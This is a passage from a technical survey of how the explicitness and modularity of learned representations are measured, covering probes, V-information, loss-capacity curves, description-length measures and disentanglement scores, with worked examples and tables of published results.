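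On code D, a random sphere has a first entry of 1 and a random cube has a first entry of 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two entries tie with probability 0.18, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The AUC for colour is also 0.9, and so is the mean. Mean AUC therefore ranks the noisy code D above code C, as linear accuracy did for colour. Defenders of simple decoders can accept this result, because if the next stage of processing is a single linear classifier, it will make fewer mistakes overall with code D.

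Averaging over values gives more weight to factors with many values. In one of Ridgeway and Mozer's tests, on images of toys, 50 of the 54 values were types of toy, and the other four described the camera's elevation and direction. A code that had lost both camera factors could still have scored 0.96. In their other test, on video-game characters, the three methods they trained with similarity labels all scored close to the maximum, so the measure barely distinguished them. It did show differences among β-VAEs, whose codes became less explicit as the pressure to separate the factors increased.

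### V-information

Mean AUC does not measure an amount of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity in bits that takes the decoder's limits into account. They fix a set V of allowed decoders, for instance all linear probes, and define the uncertainty that remains for an observer restricted to V as the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach:

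H_V(z | c) = lowest average of log₂(1/q(z | c)) over all q in V.

H_V(z | ∅) is the lowest cross-entropy in V without the code. The *V-information* from the code to the factor is the difference:

I_V(c → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | c).

For a factor with discrete values, this is the same calculation as the lower bound that Pimentel and colleagues derived from a probe's loss, but the two groups interpret the result differently. When a linear probe gives 0 bits for colour in code C, Pimentel and colleagues would regard that as a poor estimate of the true 1 bit. Xu and colleagues regard 0 bits as correct for an observer with linear probes, and 1 bit as correct for an observer with two-step decision trees.

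If V contains every possible decoder, V-information is mutual information. If it contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information is proportional to R², the share of a factor's variance that the regression explains. Xu and colleagues also require that every observer be able to ignore the code, so V-information is never negative, whereas the Bayesian mutual information of Pimentel and Cotterell can be. V-information depends on the direction of prediction, which the arrow in the notation shows, because some functions, such as those used in modern cryptography, are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

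Processing can increase V-information, even though it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both texts have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But for an observer with ordinary language-processing tools, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic. Decrypting the text therefore increases its V-information for that observer.

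Code C gives a small example of the same point. If a processing step replaces its second entry, s XOR t, with the exclusive or of both entries, the result is t, and code C becomes code A. The mutual information with colour stays at 1 bit, while the linear V-information rises from 0 bits to 1. An observer with unlimited decoders gains nothing from the step, because that observer could carry it out as part of decoding. An observer limited to linear probes could not, because an exclusive or followed by a linear probe is not a linear probe. A linear processing step would not have helped this observer, because a linear step followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe.

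V-information therefore increases when an encoder makes a factor easier to decode, and it can be higher for a trained encoder's codes than for the raw pixels. It is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the decoders in V are not too complex, the bound on the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

### InfoE

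Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, built an explicitness score called InfoE on V-information. They take V to be the linear models, with logistic regression for discrete factors and linear regression for continuous ones. They divide the V-information about each of the n factors by the uncertainty without the code, then average:

InfoE = (1/n) Σ I_V(c → z_j) / H_V(z_j | ∅).

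InfoE runs from 0 to 1, and each term is the share of a factor's uncertainty that a linear probe removes. For a continuous factor, that share is R². Unlike mean AUC, InfoE gives all factors equal weight, regardless of how many values each factor has.

| Code | Mean AUC | InfoE |
|---|---|---|
| A: (s, t) | 1 | 1 |
| B: (s + t, s − t) | 1 | 1 |
| C: (s, s XOR t) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D: noisy (s, t) | 0.90 | 0.53 |

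The noisy code, D, scores well above code C on mean AUC but only slightly above it on InfoE. This is partly because chance is 0.5 for mean AUC and 0 for InfoE. But rescaling mean AUC so that chance becomes 0 would still give 0.8 for code D and 0.5 for code C. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the examples, whereas InfoE depends on the probabilities it assigns, and a 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half of each bit of information.

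Hsu and colleagues fit their linear models without any penalty on large weights and score them on the same examples, rather than on separate data as is usual. This probably inflates the scores only slightly, because they use 10,000 evaluation images and codes only twice as long as the list of factors. The inflation would be significant with a long code and a few hundred images.

Hsu and colleagues used InfoE to compare an ordinary autoencoder with a quantized one, which rounds every entry of its code to one of 10 learned values. The quantized version was also trained with a heavy penalty on large network weights. Three of the four datasets are computer renderings, and the fourth is a version of MPI3D that shows real objects with complicated shapes. Hsu and colleagues also report the informativeness score from the DCI framework, with random forests as probes.

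| Dataset | InfoE, ordinary | InfoE, quantized | Forest score, ordinary | Forest score, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Falcor3D | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Isaac3D | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Quantization raises the average InfoE only slightly, and most of the gain comes from Isaac3D. On MPI3D, it makes the factors harder to decode with a linear probe and slightly easier with a forest. This may be because a factor with 40 values, such as the position of an arm joint, doesn't fit into an entry with only 10 values. The network has to spread the factor over several entries, and a weighted sum of them may not be able to recover it.

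The forest scores improve much more. A decision tree tests one entry at a time, which suits codes that keep each factor in its own entries, and quantization nearly doubled the average modularity score. A forest is more complex than a linear probe, but it does not decode every code better. The ordinary autoencoder's code for Shapes3D may mix the factors linearly across entries. A linear probe removes 98 per cent of the uncertainty about the factors, yet the forest scores only 0.82. A linearly mixed code would produce this pattern, although the two scores have different scales and are not strictly comparable.

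### Simple for which decoder?

The main objection to all these measures is that no decoder is simple in itself. Ridgeway and Mozer give an example against their own choice. Suppose a factor has four values, which a code places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a single entry. A linear classifier can separate 1 or 4 from the rest, but not 2 or 3, which have neighbours on both sides. Its best AUC for 2 is two thirds, because it can rank 2 above 3 and 4 but not also above 1, and the same holds for 3 by symmetry. The mean AUC is therefore 0.83, even though the entry is the factor itself. A Gaussian classifier, which fits a bell curve to each value and picks the most probable one, decodes all four values perfectly. Ridgeway and Mozer conclude that whether a code is explicit depends on how later stages of processing operate on it.

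Even "linear" can mean different things. A linear probe can decode the whole row if it computes a total for every value and picks the largest. For example, it can give value k the total kc − k²/2, which is largest for the k closest to the entry c. Like Ridgeway and Mozer's classifiers, this probe uses only weighted sums and constants, but it compares the four totals with one another instead of making four separate yes-or-no decisions.

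Explicitness also depends on whether we treat the factor as a set of categories or as a number, even when the decoder is linear in both cases. Cars3D, for example, has 24 camera directions, which could be coded as the angle itself or as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). If we treat the directions as categories, the pair has a mean AUC of 1, because it places them around a circle, where a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 23. The angle places them in a row, and its mean AUC is only 0.76. If we treat the direction as a number and use linear regression, the order reverses. The angle then has an R² of 1, and the pair has an R² of about 0.61, for the same reason that the lasso predicted azimuth poorly in the teapot experiment.

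Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that comparisons between codes also depend on which decoders an observer can use. They count two codes as equivalent for predicting a factor if neither gives the observer usable information about it that the other lacks. Two codes that look different to an observer with simple decoders may be equivalent for one whose decoders have more capacity. Codes A and C are an example when the factor is colour.

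Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about brains. One could say that a person's retina represents the identity of objects for that person, whose brain has the necessary decoder, but not for an outsider with less computing power. Likewise, an encrypted file represents its contents only for people who have the key. So a claim that a code is explicit is incomplete without a specified decoder.

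### The argument from the next layer

Ridgeway and Mozer reply that the choice of decoder should follow from how the network is built. A unit in a neural network usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, so it tests what a single unit in the next layer could extract. DiCarlo and Cox make a similar argument about neurons, and neuroscientists often call information explicit if one further stage of neural processing could extract it.

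The reply justifies using a linear probe to test the next step, but not to test what the network can eventually extract. Two units and a sum are enough to decode colour from code C. One unit computes c₁ − c₂, the other computes c₂ − c₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to 1 for blue objects and 0 for red ones. A network with two more layers could therefore fully use a factor that a linear probe misses.

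Baker and colleagues point out that linear decoding could be too strict or too lenient a test for brains. Some evidence suggests that single neurons can compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, in which case the test is too strict. But a linear probe can use every entry of the code at once, so the test is too lenient if each neuron connects to only a few others and may not have access to all the entries.

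*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially more factors than it has neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to extract each one. But the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it cannot extract all those factors one by one. A researcher's success in probing for one factor therefore does not show that any unit in the next layer computes the same thing.

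### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for linear probes would be stronger if networks generally learned codes that suit them, a claim known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction in the space of its codes, so that moving along the direction increases the feature. The weak form claims this only for some features.

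*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks consist largely of weighted sums, which can manipulate a feature with little distortion if it lies along a direction. This is a plausible reason why networks might represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues list many supporting results from language models, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the truthfulness of statements.

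They also list counterexamples to the strong form. The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. This contradicts the idea of one direction per feature, but a linear probe could still pick out each day, as it could each camera direction. Linear probes have more trouble with a recurrent network that stores a word's position in concentric shells, because no flat boundary can isolate a shell that lies inside another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

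Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. Existing theory does not help much either, because it covers only a model's last layer, where the code feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues regard as an open problem.

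Another of their examples shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the researcher's choice of factor. OthelloGPT is a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent. Linear probes for whether a stone belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Like colour in code C, a stone's colour is the exclusive or of two facts: whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

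Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims that an experiment can refute. Each claim specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, and it holds if some linear probe predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the network uses the feature needs a separate test. They also warn against assuming linearity without trying alternatives. They cite work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Eastwood and colleagues' E score combines results from probes with a range of capacities, so it doesn't require choosing one decoder in advance.

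## Explicitness as the cost of decoding

A linear probe cannot find colour in code C, but a decision tree with two tests in a row decodes it perfectly. Both facts matter to someone who wants to use the code, and a researcher who chooses a single probe in advance learns only one of them. Several groups have therefore trained a series of probes on the same code and measured how decoding improves as the probes get more resources. On this approach, a code is more explicit when its factors can be decoded with fewer resources, which some researchers measure as probe capacity and others as the number of labelled examples.

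### Loss-capacity curves

Eastwood and colleagues measure the difficulty of decoding by probe capacity. They choose a family of probes, such as decision trees, and a list of increasing capacities κ₁, …, κ_T, such as tree depths. At each capacity they train the best probe they can for a factor and record its loss on test data. A plot of these losses against capacity is the code's *loss-capacity curve* for that factor.

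The lowest point of the curve gives the informativeness score I. The explicitness score, E, depends on the area between the curve and a horizontal line at that lowest point:

Area = Σ [½(ℓ_{t−1} + ℓ_t) − ℓ_min] × (κ_t − κ_{t−1}).

Here ℓ_t is the loss at capacity κ_t, ℓ_min is the lowest loss on the curve, and the sum starts at t = 2 and stops at the capacity where the loss reaches ℓ_min. The score is then

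E = 1 − Area / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where ℓ_base is the loss from predicting without the code, for example by random guessing, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss one could hope for, usually zero. The denominator is the area of a triangle. A code whose loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base at the lowest capacity to ℓ_best at the highest fills the triangle exactly, and its E is 0. If the weakest probe already reaches the code's lowest loss, the area is zero and E is 1. E is negative, down to a minimum of −1, if the loss stays high for most of the range and falls only near the end. The overall score is the average over factors.

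Suppose the capacities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. The table shows four possible curves.

| Curve | Losses at capacities 1 to 4 | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls early | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Flat and middling | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flat at the baseline | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Falls late | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

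On the first curve, the loss averages 0.45 between capacities 1 and 2, which is 0.35 above the minimum of 0.1. Between 2 and 3 it averages 0.2, which is 0.1 above the minimum. The area between the curve and the minimum is therefore 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. The triangle's area is ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so E is 1 − 0.45/1.5 = 0.70.

The third curve belongs to a code that carries no information about the factor. Probes with more capacity do no better than the weakest one, so the code gets a perfect E. An E score therefore means little without the informativeness score.

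The second and fourth curves show a less obvious problem with E, which can give the better code a lower score. The fourth code is as good as the second at capacities 1 to 3 and much better at capacity 4, yet its E is only half that of the second. E compares each code with its own lowest loss, so a code scores lower if it carries additional information that only a strong probe can extract. An earlier proposal, *Pareto Probing* (2020), avoids this by measuring the area under the frontier of the best accuracies that probes reach at each level of complexity. A code that is at least as good as another at every level therefore cannot score lower. However, this single number combines how much information there is with how easy it is to extract, which Eastwood and colleagues wanted to keep separate.

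### The same codes with different probes

The four small codes for shape and colour show how much E depends on the family of probes. The next table gives results for decision trees with depths from 1 to 4, averaged over the two factors. Loss is measured in bits, so the baseline is 1.

| Code | Loss at depth 1 | Loss at depths 2 to 4 | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (s, t) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: (s + t, s − t) | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
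| C: (s, s XOR t) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| D: noisy (s, t) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |

Code D is the least informative but has a perfect E, since a single test extracts all the information it contains. Code B has a lower E than code C because a tree tests one entry at a time, and B spreads each factor over both entries. A linear probe, however, decodes B perfectly and fails on C's colours, so with a family of neural networks whose weakest member is a linear probe, B would have an E of 1 and C would have a lower E.

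Eastwood and colleagues found the same effect on MPI3D-Real. They used three families of probes. The neural networks started from a linear probe and then gained two hidden layers of increasing width. The random forests had 100 trees each, and their maximum depth rose from 1 to 32. The number of random Fourier features rose from 16 to 131,072.

| Code | I, networks | E, networks | I, Fourier | E, Fourier | I, forests | E, forests |
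|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy true values | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Linearly mixed true values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pre-trained ResNet18 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The linearly mixed values have a perfect explicitness score (E) when decoded with networks but only 0.72 with forests, although their informativeness is 1.0 in both cases. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report a separate explicitness score for each family of decoders.

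The bottom row suggests that E does not reliably show what training an encoder achieves. With networks, the raw pixels have the same E as ResNet18 and a higher one than the VAE or the β-VAE. With forests, the pixels have a higher E than all three. The trained encoders have a clearly higher E only with Fourier features. Similarly, on Cars3D the VAE's E is 0.80 against 0.84 for the pixels with networks, 0.81 against 0.82 with forests, and 0.87 against 0.64 with Fourier features.

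### Measuring capacity and size

Part of the explanation is how Eastwood and colleagues measured a network's capacity. They counted only the parameters it has beyond those of a linear probe on the same code, so all linear probes share the lowest capacity. But a linear probe that picks one of three camera heights has 33 parameters on a code of 10 numbers and 36,867 on the 12,288 numbers of an image. The curve for pixels therefore starts with a far more flexible probe, which lowers its first loss and raises E. Counting all the parameters would not settle the matter, because how to measure a neural network's capacity is an open research question. For forests and Fourier features, the depth of the trees and the number of features are more natural measures.

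E also depends on the scale of the capacity axis. Suppose capacities 1 to 4 in the first example stood for probes with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the researcher plotted the parameter counts themselves, the curve that falls early would have an E of 0.98 instead of 0.70, because most of the axis would lie between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, where the loss has stopped falling.

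Extending the range has a similar effect. For colour in code C, E is 0 with trees of depths 1 and 2, 0.67 with depths 1 to 4, and 0.97 with depths 1 to 32. The losses at depths 1 and 2 are the same in all three cases, but the triangle in the denominator grows with the highest capacity. E scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same probes, range and scale.

Within a single study, the ranking of codes may be more robust than their scores. Eastwood and colleagues recomputed E with logarithmic and linear scales and found that the order of the codes hardly changed, except for the raw pixels when the probes were networks. This exception affects the comparison used to judge whether a trained encoder improves on its input.

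Long codes have an advantage even among trained encoders, and for this reason Eastwood and colleagues added a size score,

S = (number of factors) / (number of entries in the code).

S is 1 when the code has one entry per factor, and it approaches 0 as the code gets longer. The table gives the scores for autoencoders on MPI3D-Real, which has seven factors, using networks as probes.

| Entries in the code | I | E | S |
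|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

E rises from 0.72 with 10 entries to 0.93 with 500. Most of the gain comes from the linear probe, which does much better on long codes, as expected given that it has about fifty times as many weights. The shortest code is an exception, with an E of 0.74, slightly higher than the next two. This is probably the flat-curve problem again, since a code that has lost information has a higher minimum loss and its curve therefore falls less.

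A linear probe with more weights usually needs more training examples, but the capacity axis does not show this need for data. Eastwood and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 to 10,000 training images instead of 295,000. With less data, the gaps were wider between short and long codes, and between learned codes and the synthetic ones.

### Description length

Another measure of how hard a factor is to decode is how much a probe has to learn from labelled examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat this as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the codes of n inputs, but only Alice knows the factor's value for each one, and she wants to send Bob all n values in as few bits as possible. If the factor has m equally likely values and Alice ignores the codes, she needs n log₂ m bits. If a probe predicts the values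 well from the codes, she needs far fewer bits for the values, but Bob must also have the probe. The *description length* is the total number of bits needed for the values and the probe together.

Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ values without using the codes, and then both she and Bob train the same probe on them, starting from the same random seed. She uses its predictions to compress the next block of values, after which both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

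L_online = t₁ log₂ m + Σ log₂(1/p(z | c)),

where the sum runs over all the later examples and p is the probability assigned by the latest probe, which has not yet seen the example in question. A code that lets probes predict well after a few examples gives a short message.

In the *variational code*, Alice does send the probe. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a second distribution β. The total is

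L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + average of Σ log₂(1/p_θ(z | c)),

with the average taken over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe. It is low when most weights can stay close to the prior, so a simple rule costs less to send than a complicated one.

Their main test used ELMo, a pre-trained language model, and about 950,000 words labelled with 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's code does not depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real parts of speech (93.7 per cent). But the real parts of speech had the shorter description length, at 163 kilobits with the variational code and 173 with the online code, compared with 267 and 302 for the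 random tags.

The variational method also removes units that a probe does not need, which shows where the difference comes from. Both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The part-of-speech probe kept 33 and 49 units in those layers, while the random-tag probe kept 214 and 137. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe designs. Description length gave the right order for all ten, while accuracy gave the wrong order for eight.

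Because the two methods ranked codes alike in most of their experiments, Voita and Titov infer that needing little data and needing a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity that links the codes to the labels. That inference seems too general, because in Turgeman and Tirer's example of two clouds of points, the same simple rule works before and after the projection to fewer dimensions but takes far more data to learn in the larger space. An E score from a very large training set would not show this difference, but the online code would.

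### Surplus description length

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out that description length has a weakness of its own in that it depends on the size of the dataset. They plot a probe's expected loss L(i) against the number i of examples it has learned from. Description length is the area under this curve from the first example in the dataset to the last, so a larger dataset can change which code scores best.

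Their illustration is a larger version of codes C and D. Each input is a string of 300 random bits, and the factor is whether a fixed but unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. One code is the string itself, and the other is a single-bit copy of the factor, flipped with probability 0.1. On the string, a learner that solves linear equations is close to guessing until it has seen about 300 examples, after which it makes no mistakes. On the noisy bit, it reaches its best loss of 0.47 bits almost at once.

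To remove the dependence on the size of the dataset, Whitney and colleagues let the user choose a target loss ε that counts as solving the task. The *surplus description length* is the area between the curve and the target,

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where the sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples. It stops growing once the probe reaches the target. A simpler measure, the *ε sample complexity*, is the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss is at most ε. The table gives approximate values for the illustration.

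| Measure | 300-bit string | Noisy bit |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, 300 examples | 300 bits | 141 bits |
| Description length, 1,000 examples | 300 bits | 469 bits |
| SDL, target of 0.5 bits | 150 bits | 0 bits |
| SDL, target of 0.1 bits | 270 bits | infinite |

The noisy bit has the shorter description length with 300 examples but not with 1,000. With SDL, which representation is better depends on the target loss instead of the dataset size. The noisy bit is better if a loss of 0.5 bits is acceptable, but useless if the loss must be 0.1 bits. This is an improvement because a user can justify a target, whereas dataset size is often accidental. For research without a particular application, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target.

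With real data, too, the code with the shortest description length can depend on the number of labelled examples. Whitney and colleagues compared three codes for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images: the raw pixels, the code of a VAE trained on the digits, and the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify small colour photographs. With 60 labelled digits, the VAE had the shortest description length, at 94 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 123 for the photograph network and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 digits, the photograph network had by far the shortest, at 2,165 nats, against about 4,900 for the VAE and 5,000 for the pixels.

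With 60 digits, SDL with a target of 0.1 gave only lower bounds, because no probe reached the target. With all the digits, it was 261 for the photograph network and 1,837 for the pixels. The VAE's probe still missed the target, so its SDL is known only to be above 1,705, and could be lower or higher than that of the pixels. The sample complexities were 3,395 digits for the photograph network, 31,936 for the pixels and more than 31,936 for the VAE. Unlike E with neural networks on MPI3D-Real, these measures put one trained encoder, the photograph network, well ahead of the pixels. However, that network was not trained on digits, and the VAE, which was, did no better than the pixels.

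SDL still depends on the probe and how it learns. A neural network trained by gradient descent would probably need far more than 300 examples to find the rule in the string of bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning methods. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* does something similar for description length, switching between probes of different capacities as the data grow, so that a simple probe can handle the early examples and a more complex one the later ones. The resulting description length reflects both the capacity of the probes and the amount of data.

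### What current work uses

Among measures of decoding cost, description length appears to be the most common in work from 2025 and 2026, at least on language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the variational version to follow 50 training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes. They divided the description length for a trained model by that of the same model before training, on seven tasks such as finding names or judging sentiment. The ratio began to improve after about 1,000 steps and settled after about 10,000, in runs of 143,000 steps. Models with more than 100 million parameters ended with ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than those of smaller models on tasks that involve meaning, but similar ratios on grammar.

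*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length to measure the effort of extracting gender. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also use description-length probes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online version of description length to Chronos, a time-series model, and repeats each test with random labels.

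Surplus description length has a recent descendant with a different purpose. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study what a language model learns when developers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a specific task. The best possible loss is usually unknown there, so they subtract the loss that the finished model reaches on test data:

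EDL = L_online − n × (final test loss).

They use this *excess description length* (EDL) to measure how much generalisable information the model learned from its n training examples. As a score for codes, it would have the same flaw as E, because it can't distinguish a factor that a probe learns at once from random labels that the probe never learns to predict. Both have an EDL near zero because the loss ends where it began.

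E itself is less common. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, apply it to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's code as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. They tested four factors of a sentence: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. I and E were both high for the rewritten codes of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and lower for the models' original codes. However, they did not report S, and longer codes tend to have a higher E, so some of the difference in E may come from length.

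Other studies cover only the older parts of the framework. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports the modularity score D, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) analyses the three original DCI scores. Many papers on language models use only a linear probe. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of the work that mentions the linear representation hypothesis assumes it to justify linear tools.

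Researchers can also report the score of every probe in a series instead of reducing the scores to one number. *LatentVerse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for probes ranging from linear models to multilayer networks. The paper compares two codes computed from UK Biobank data, one from electrocardiograms and the other from magnetic resonance images of the heart. For the PQ interval, a measure of the timing of the heartbeat, even the simple probes did well on the electrocardiogram code, and the image code did worse. Readers can see from such scores both how informative a code is and how complex a probe must be to decode it, without anyone having to choose a scale for capacity.

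## Modularity: whether decodable factors are kept apart

A linear probe decodes both shape and colour from code B, (s + t, s − t), without error. Suppose someone wants to turn a red cube blue by editing one entry of its code, which is (0, 0). Raising the first entry to 2 gives (2, 0), the code of a blue sphere. Changing only the second entry gives a code that no object has. Every edit to a single entry of code B that leads to another object's code changes both shape and colour, whereas in code A, (s, t), every such edit changes only one of them.

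The main reason to want modularity as well as decodability is its benefit to later tasks. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) argues that these tasks can safely ignore the parts of a separated code that they don't need, and can combine the values of different parts in new ways. A program that sorts objects by shape can drop the second entry of code A, so that colour cannot influence the sorting. If it drops either entry of code B, it loses half of the information about shape and keeps half a bit about colour. The paper also suggests that separated parts are in effect separate representations, so a system could add new ones as it meets new aspects of the world.

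Code B is easy to unmix once the right edit is known. Adding 1 to the first entry and subtracting 1 from the second always turns a red object blue and leaves its shape alone. But finding this edit usually takes examples with known colours. With a modular code, a person can vary one entry at a time and look at what changes. Hsu and colleagues did this with their quantized autoencoder on Isaac3D, a set of computer-rendered robot scenes. When they changed one entry of an image's code and rebuilt the image, they usually saw one factor change, sometimes two. Modularity therefore matters most to people who lack labels for the factors or don't know in advance which factors to look for.

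### Modularity and compactness scores

Ridgeway and Mozer score modularity one entry at a time. They estimate the mutual information m_if between entry i and each factor f, after sorting the entry's values into 20 bins. Let θ_i be the largest of these values. An ideal entry would have the value θ_i for one factor and zero for all the others, and the deviation from this ideal is

δ_i = Σ m_if² / [θ_i² (N − 1)],

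where N is the number of factors and the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. The entry's modularity is 1 − δ_i, and the code's modularity is the average over entries. An entry scores 1 if it carries information about only one factor, and 0 if it carries the same amount about every factor.

The D and C scores of the DCI framework depend on how a probe uses the code. Eastwood and colleagues calculate both scores from a table of importances, in which R_ij is the contribution of entry i to predicting factor j, and the importances for each factor add up to 1. With a lasso probe, the importances come from the sizes of the weights. With a random forest, they come from how well the tests on an entry sort the examples by factor value. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which estimates how much each entry contributes to the accuracy of the predictions.

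For the D score, one divides each entry's importances by their sum, which gives shares P_ij, and computes

D_i = 1 − Σ P_ij log_K(1/P_ij),

where K is the number of factors. D_i is 1 if the entry matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall D is an average that gives more weight to entries with more total importance, so unused entries do not count. The C score, for compactness, applies the same formula to each factor instead of each entry:

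C_j = 1 − Σ R_ij log_L(1/R_ij),

where L is the number of entries. C_j is 1 if the probe needs a single entry to predict the factor.

Hsu and colleagues' InfoM returns to mutual information but divides it by the factor's entropy, so that factors with many values don't dominate. For each entry, they take the largest of these normalised values as a share of their sum. They average the shares over entries and rescale the result:

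InfoM = (average share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of factors. InfoC does the same for each factor across entries. Before computing either, Hsu and colleagues remove entries that hardly vary.

The three modularity scores agree on perfect separation and complete mixing but differ on intermediate cases. The next table assumes that all factors have the same entropy and that a probe's importances are proportional to the information in the entry.

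| What one entry carries | Ridgeway and Mozer | InfoM | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about one factor only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two factors in all, twice as much about one as the other | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Two factors in all, equal amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven factors in all, equal amounts about two of them | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Ridgeway and Mozer's score squares the unwanted information, so small amounts of it barely lower the score. The score also depends heavily on the number of factors. An entry that mixes two factors evenly scores 0 if those are the only factors in the dataset, but 0.83 if there are five others that it doesn't encode. A modularity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was used and how many factors there were.

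Code B gets the lowest possible score, 0, on all three measures of modularity, even though a linear probe decodes both factors exactly. Each entry carries half a bit of information about each factor, so δ is 0.25/0.25 = 1 for both entries, and Ridgeway and Mozer's score is 0. The probe recovers shape as ½c₁ + ½c₂ and colour as ½c₁ − ½c₂. All four weights have the same size, so every importance is one half, and both D and C are 0.

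### An entry that is informative only in company

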